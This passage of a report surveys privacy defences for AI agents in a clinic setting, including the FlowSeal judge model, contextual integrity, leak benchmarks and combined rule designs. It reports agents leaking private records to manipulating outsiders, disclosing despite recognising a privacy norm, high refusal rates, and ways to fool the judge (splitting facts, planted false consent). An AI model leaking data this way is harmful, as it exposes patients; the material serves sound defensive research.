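In September 2026, Shim and colleagues introduced FlowSeal, which uses a second model to decide whether a message reveals anything from protected records. They designed it for cases where an outsider persuades an agent to disclose private information through requests that look like routine work. Telling the agent to protect privacy works poorly in these cases because the agent may not realise that complying would disclose private information.

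FlowSeal therefore makes the check outside the agent's conversation:

1. The system registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. Code between the agent and its tools tracks which records the agent has read.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, the code allows trusted recipients and blocks banned ones.
4. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the proposed message with the protected records and answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.
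5. If the answer is BLOCKED, the agent can ask the owner for permission.

The judging model never receives the outsider's requests, so an outsider can't argue with it directly. The agent also can't skip the check, because the code runs it automatically.

In one type of attack, the share of sensitive items that leaked fell from 52.2% with an earlier prompt-based defence to 0.5% with FlowSeal. In the attack that worked best against the earlier defence, it fell from 75.6% to 2.3%. Across all eight attack types, FlowSeal leaked 0–3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% for the most useful of the five other defences. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, it stopped all the leaks that a different defence had allowed.

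Shim and colleagues also replaced the judge with fixed answers. When the system allowed everything that would have gone to the judge, 24.9% of sensitive items leaked. Blocking all of it reduced leaks to 1.3%, but the agent completed no harmless tasks. The system therefore needs the judge to be both useful and reasonably safe.

FlowSeal is much worse at releasing data when it should. In another test, the owner had instructions to agree whenever the agent asked, but only 32.7% of legitimate disclosures went through, compared with 61–86% for the other defences. The agent often failed to ask for permission, which would frustrate a clinic whose patients are waiting for letters.

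A proof shows that protected information can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the judge makes a mistake. The judge is a language model, and it sometimes misses paraphrased information. It also blocks some harmless messages that merely mention a record. In the attack with a 2.3% item leak rate, 2.4% of attempts leaked something. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 30 times would have about a 52% chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.976³⁰ ≈ 0.52).

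Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, so it is unclear how the judge would respond to a message containing instructions aimed at it. They also point out that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. Because the judge has to read the protected records, the clinic would need to run it locally or use a host that is allowed to receive them.

### Choosing between the three methods

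| Method | What it guarantees | What it costs | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the data | The client removes the details it detects, but others may still identify the person | Lost detail, and sometimes a worse answer | The original, the changed text and the table of placeholders |
| Asking a person | Nothing leaves without someone's decision, but that decision may be wrong | Staff time and attention | Who approved the transfer, when, and what the prompt showed |
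| Asking a model | No firm guarantee, only a measured error rate | In FlowSeal's tests, about 1.7 cents per run and 37% more delay | One word, unless the client saves more |

The clinic's three blocked transfers need different methods. For the drug search, the client can send only two drug names from a fixed list. FlowSeal's judge would probably block this search, because the names come from a protected record and the judge checks only whether a message reveals something, not whether revealing it would be acceptable.

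The judge is better suited to the appointment confirmation, because it can compare the message with the two other patients' letters and find nothing from either in it. The doctor has to decide about the translated letter, because the purpose of the email is to disclose health information to the patient.

The clinic can also combine the methods by sending the doctor only the messages that the judge blocks. This would reduce the number of prompts, but nobody would review a message that the judge wrongly marked as safe. Staff should therefore check a random sample of the messages the judge approves. They can do this only if the client saves each message, the records the judge compared it with, and the version of the judging model. FlowSeal's judge doesn't explain its answers, because an explanation could reveal what the records contain.

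## When the right recipient depends on context

The clinic's rule can block a letter that should go out and release data that should stay in, such as the unpublished accounts it would let the translation company receive. The best-known explanation of such mistakes is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity. She judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of the setting the information came from, such as medicine or education, rather than by how secret the information is.

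### The five parts of a flow

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, required both the gathering and the spreading of information to suit its context. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters:

- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
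- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "required by law"

A description that omits one of these is ambiguous, and people may judge the same practice differently. The roles in which senders and recipients act also matter. A doctor who is also a patient's neighbour may learn the patient's diagnosis as a doctor, but not as a neighbour.

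Nissenbaum (2011) writes in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that patients accept that their doctor may share their information with specialists, but would be shocked if the doctor sold it to a marketing company.

Nissenbaum presumes that existing norms are sound, but accepts that they can be wrong. She tests them against the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purpose of the setting. Medical confidentiality serves the purpose of medicine because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. That purpose can also justify sharing information against a patient's wishes, for example when a doctor reports a contagious disease to health officials.

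### One diagnosis and two secure recipients

Suppose the clinic's patient with epilepsy works in a warehouse. The assistant could send her diagnosis to a neurologist or to her employer's medical department. Both are in the EU, have passed the same audit and have clearance for health data.

| Parameter | Referral | Disclosure to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Clinic | Clinic |
| Recipient | Neurologist | Employer's medical department |
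| Subject | Patient | Patient |
| Type of information | Epilepsy diagnosis | Epilepsy diagnosis |
| Terms | In confidence, for treatment | Without the patient's knowledge or consent |

The clinic's matching rule allows the diagnosis to go to both the neurologist and the employer, because the secrecy level, category and region are the same, but only the referral to the neurologist is appropriate. Raising the diagnosis's class would block the referral too, and lowering the employer's tier would misstate how well it protects data.

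A list of permitted readers can separate these two recipients, but it fails when the terms of sharing change. If the patient asks the clinic to tell her employer whether she can safely work on ladders, the medical department can now properly receive a short statement about her fitness for work, though it still doesn't need the diagnosis.

This is a problem for any scheme built on sensitivity classes and trust tiers, because neither accounts for the recipient's role in this patient's life or the reason for the transfer.

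Nissenbaum allows simpler schemes in closed settings. The designers of a hospital's access-control system can count on a limited range of people and data, so they might reasonably sort medical conditions into two groups and restrict information about mental disorders more tightly. A clinic could similarly defend using ranked sensitivity classes and trust tiers for a tool that only prepares referrals. The argument is weaker for an assistant that also reads email and calendars, because it constantly carries information from one setting into another.

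### ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and AgentDAM

If levels can't settle these cases, the model might be able to. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger et al., 2026) traces how researchers have tested this. ConfAIde (2024) asked models to reason about short written scenarios. PrivacyLens (2024) turned such scenarios into partly completed agent tasks, but gave the model all the context at once and judged only its final action. AgentDAM (2025) tested whether web agents used private information that their task didn't require.

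In early tests of scenarios with several parties, GPT-3.5 leaked confidential information 95% of the time and GPT-4 did so 22% of the time, according to *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025), a talk by the researcher who led ConfAIde. In half of the cases where GPT-4 leaked information, it had explicitly acknowledged the privacy requirement.

### Leaks by current agents

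Newer tests let agents search realistic applications and act. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague a status update. Each scenario had items the message had to include and items it had to leave out. On average, agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios.

A model could be good at including the right information and still leak often. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything it should in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8%, partly because it refused 41.9% of requests, and it leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted.

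People can disagree about what counts as a leak. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check a to-do list and message Nora about what remained. It sent her all 12 items, including errands involving a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. Goel and Gurevych count this as a leak because Nora needed only a status update, but some users would say the agent did as they asked.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on 936 tasks across 11 applications. A language model proposed which details each recipient should not receive. It then judged each detail from the viewpoints of a privacy enthusiast, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy, and the researchers kept only the details on which all three judgments agreed. They also checked each restriction against a law or policy. The agents were not given these restrictions and had to work out what was appropriate.

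| Model | Agent software | Tasks completed | Leaked on first run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

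Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had already leaked, so neither set of figures estimates how often agents leak in ordinary use. The comparisons between agents are more informative. The same model leaked more in one piece of agent software than in another, so a clinic would have to test the whole product, not only the model.

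On average, the 12 agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Much like a ladder of sensitivity, the agents protected information that looks secret in any setting but neglected information that is harmless in some settings and not in others.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. Staab and colleagues built PrivacyBench, a set of 986 task sequences in which new emails and calendar entries arrive between steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash avoided a leak in 89.5% of steps but completed only 52.9% of sequences without one. This is close to the 51% expected with about six steps per sequence and independent errors (0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51).

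### Recognising a norm and following it

Models often identify a disclosure as inappropriate but make it anyway. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which covers tasks that involve images, Qwen3-VL-30B was good at identifying inappropriate sharing when asked, but it leaked images in over 90% of the cases where it should have withheld them. GPT-5 leaked text or images in 60.2% of such cases.

*Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) looks for the same gap inside a model. A simple classifier could identify from the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, whether a disclosure was appropriate. The model still disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. At least for this model, the problem seems to be applying the norm more than learning it.

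Making an agent consider the recipient before it writes may reduce leaks. When Goel and Gurevych told three models to first name the recipient and the norms that applied to that recipient, the average leak rate on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of outputs with all the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%.

A general reminder had much less effect in PrivacyBench. When Staab and colleagues told three models to preserve the user's privacy, the share of steps without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a general instruction to protect privacy doesn't specify whose expectations the model should consider.

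PrivacyFlow, the system that Staab and colleagues designed, goes further and plans each step before acting:

1. It rates the sensitivity of each item and looks for moves between settings, such as from family to work.
2. It drafts a plan, noting where each item came from and what each recipient already knows.
3. It predicts what each recipient could infer from the new information.
4. It checks each flow against the norms of the original setting.
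5. It approves the plan, blocks it or asks the user, and may first remove details or make them less precise.

Across six models, this reduced the number of leaking steps by 53–80%. The effect on task success varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 1, average task success fell from 0.970 to 0.942 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but from 0.902 to 0.716 with DeepSeek V3.2. GPT-5.4 consulted a simulated user in 89.4% of steps, and a doctor would soon tire of being consulted that often.

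### Training for contextual integrity

Training could make this reasoning part of the model's normal behaviour. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first had models reason explicitly about whether a disclosure was appropriate. The models leaked less but became less helpful. It then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour those of its answers that score well, to improve both privacy and helpfulness.

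A training program that scores answers only by searching for forbidden keywords will miss a paraphrased diagnosis. The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) suggests using language models as judges and collecting more varied human judgements. It also finds that larger models generally do better on contextual-integrity tasks.

Human judgements won't always agree, however, because norms vary between cultures, organisations and users, as Goel and Gurevych warn. A model trained on American office workers might misjudge what a Portuguese patient expects her family to know. Researchers have also rarely challenged the underlying theory, contextual integrity. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* cites a study that found no dissenters among computer scientists who discuss the theory.

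### Cutting data down to the task

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a 2024 design that puts a data minimiser between the user's information and the agent. The minimiser passes on only what the task needs, so an outsider who later manipulates the agent can't obtain the rest. For a restaurant booking, the agent might receive the user's free evenings but not the medical appointments that fill the others.

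Deciding what information a task needs is the hard part, because users make requests in ordinary language. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) treats this as a search for the version of a prompt that discloses the least while still getting a useful answer. Researchers can measure simpler methods against the results. A clinic would have to run the search on its own machines.

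Another approach reduces the private data in a tool call just before it is sent. In a small study of 20 tasks, *ToolMinimize* (2026) found unnecessary private data in 81.5% of GPT-4o's tool calls, 81.0% of Llama's and 87.5% of Claude's. It proposes software outside the model that rewrites each call. Such software can remove a name from a search, but it can't hide what an agent reveals through its behaviour on a website. *SPILLage* (2026) measures both kinds of oversharing on Amazon and eBay.

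*GapLeak* (2026) examines what happens when an online form requests information the user hasn't supplied. A person might skip the field or leave the site, but an agent may find the answer in a more sensitive source. For example, if a taxi company's form has a field for why a patient needs help getting into the car, the clinic's assistant could copy the reason from her medical record. The client could prevent this by giving the agent access only to the sources the task requires.

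Minimising the data shared doesn't remove the need to judge who should receive it. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy simply means sharing less. A neurologist may need 20 years of a patient's notes, while even the word "epilepsy" is too much for an employer to receive.

### Predictable rules or flexible judgement

The first argument for fixed rules is consistency. A rule in code gives the same answer whenever its inputs are the same, whereas Google (2025) warns that an agent's model may behave differently when it receives the same input twice. Repeated runs exposed more leaks in Guo and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked on 32.5% of tasks in the first run, and on 46.0% of tasks it leaked at least once in five runs.

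Fixed rules are also easier to audit. The clinic can reconstruct a decision months later from the label, the service's grade and the edition of the table. To reconstruct a contextual decision, it would need the model version and everything the model had read. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that another organisation may control the logs the clinic needs.

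Prompt injection is another reason not to let the agent decide. An attacker could plant a message saying that the patient has agreed to tell her employer everything. An agent's sense of what is proper to share can also shift without an attacker. *Got a Secret?* (2026) finds that agents become more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so.

Supporters of contextual judgement reply that a consistent rule can repeat the same mistake every time, such as sending the diagnosis to the employer or stopping the patient's own letter. Checks that ignore context can also remove information the task requires. When Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove sensitive items from finished messages without knowing the task, leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

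A fixed rule can refer to context, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nissenbaum finds all five parameters in US privacy rules for health and financial data. The clinic could write the rule "Send a diagnosis to a specialist only if the patient's file contains an open referral to that specialist." Code can enforce this rule without a model's judgement.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes CSAgent, a system in which developers write context-aware policies in advance, with help from a language model, and can review them before use. Fixed code then enforces the policies. How many situations anyone can foresee is still disputed. For example, a clinic can write a policy for referrals because they follow a pattern, but a doctor's request to "let her family know how she's doing" follows no pattern the clinic could write down.

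### Contextual judgement under a fixed ceiling

The clinic can use fixed rules to set the outer limit and let contextual judgement narrow it. A transfer goes ahead only if both checks allow it:

allowed transfers = allowed by the fixed rule ∩ appropriate in context

If an attacker completely deceives the contextual check, the agent can still send only what the fixed rule permits. The clinic's transfers would come out like this:

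| Transfer | Fixed rule | Contextual check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis to the neurologist for a referral | Allow | Allow | Sent |
| Diagnosis to the employer without consent | Allow | Refuse | Blocked |
| Fitness statement to the employer at the patient's request | Allow | Allow | Sent |
| Patient's letter to her own ungraded email provider | Refuse | Allow | Referred to the doctor |

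As the last row shows, the contextual check in this design can stop transfers that the fixed rule wrongly allows, but it can't release transfers that the rule wrongly blocks, so the clinic still needs its release procedure. The check will also wrongly block some transfers itself. Suppose the fixed rule allows 1,000 transfers, of which 40 are inappropriate. A check that caught 70% of those 40 and wrongly blocked 5% of the other 960 would stop 28 inappropriate transfers and 48 proper ones.

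*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither fixed controls nor contextual rules in a prompt are enough alone. Fixed controls can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but can't stop it from oversharing with an approved one, and contextual rules work only if the agent follows them. The paper proposes running a separate program beside each agent that intercepts every request and can allow it, change it, refuse it or ask a person.

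Tran and colleagues' design sends each request to either the fixed rules or a contextual check, depending on the risk. They acknowledge that an attacker could supply false context to get the contextual check to approve a forbidden transfer. A clinic would be safer applying the fixed rules to every request first and using the contextual check only on those the rules allow.

In Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), a language model writes a policy before the task starts. The model reads the user's request and other trusted information, then lists what the agent may do for that purpose. Code enforces the policy without consulting the model again. Like CaMeL's planning model, the policy model never reads an email that arrives during the task. The email therefore can't change the policy, even if it contains a relevant fact that the model lacked, such as a neurologist's request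 for an earlier scan. A clinic could adopt this design and reject any generated policy that exceeds the ceilings in its own table.

The evidence for combining the two is encouraging but incomplete. The closest test is FlowSeal, which needed both its fixed lists of recipients and its judging model to work well, but those lists did not include data classes or graded services. Tran and colleagues report no experiments, and the dissertation on reinforcement learning leaves combining trained models with outside controls to future work.

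PrivacyFlow shows why code has to enforce the outer limit. Its planner gives the executing model a list of approved data, but nothing forces the model to follow it. In matched runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, planning prevented 382 leaks and introduced 57 new ones. A check that could only refuse or shorten a proposed message would be less likely to create new leaks, because it could not add anything.

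Both checks also depend on where their facts come from. The clinic should look up the neurologist's role in its own directory and the patient's consent in her file, because anyone can claim either in an email.
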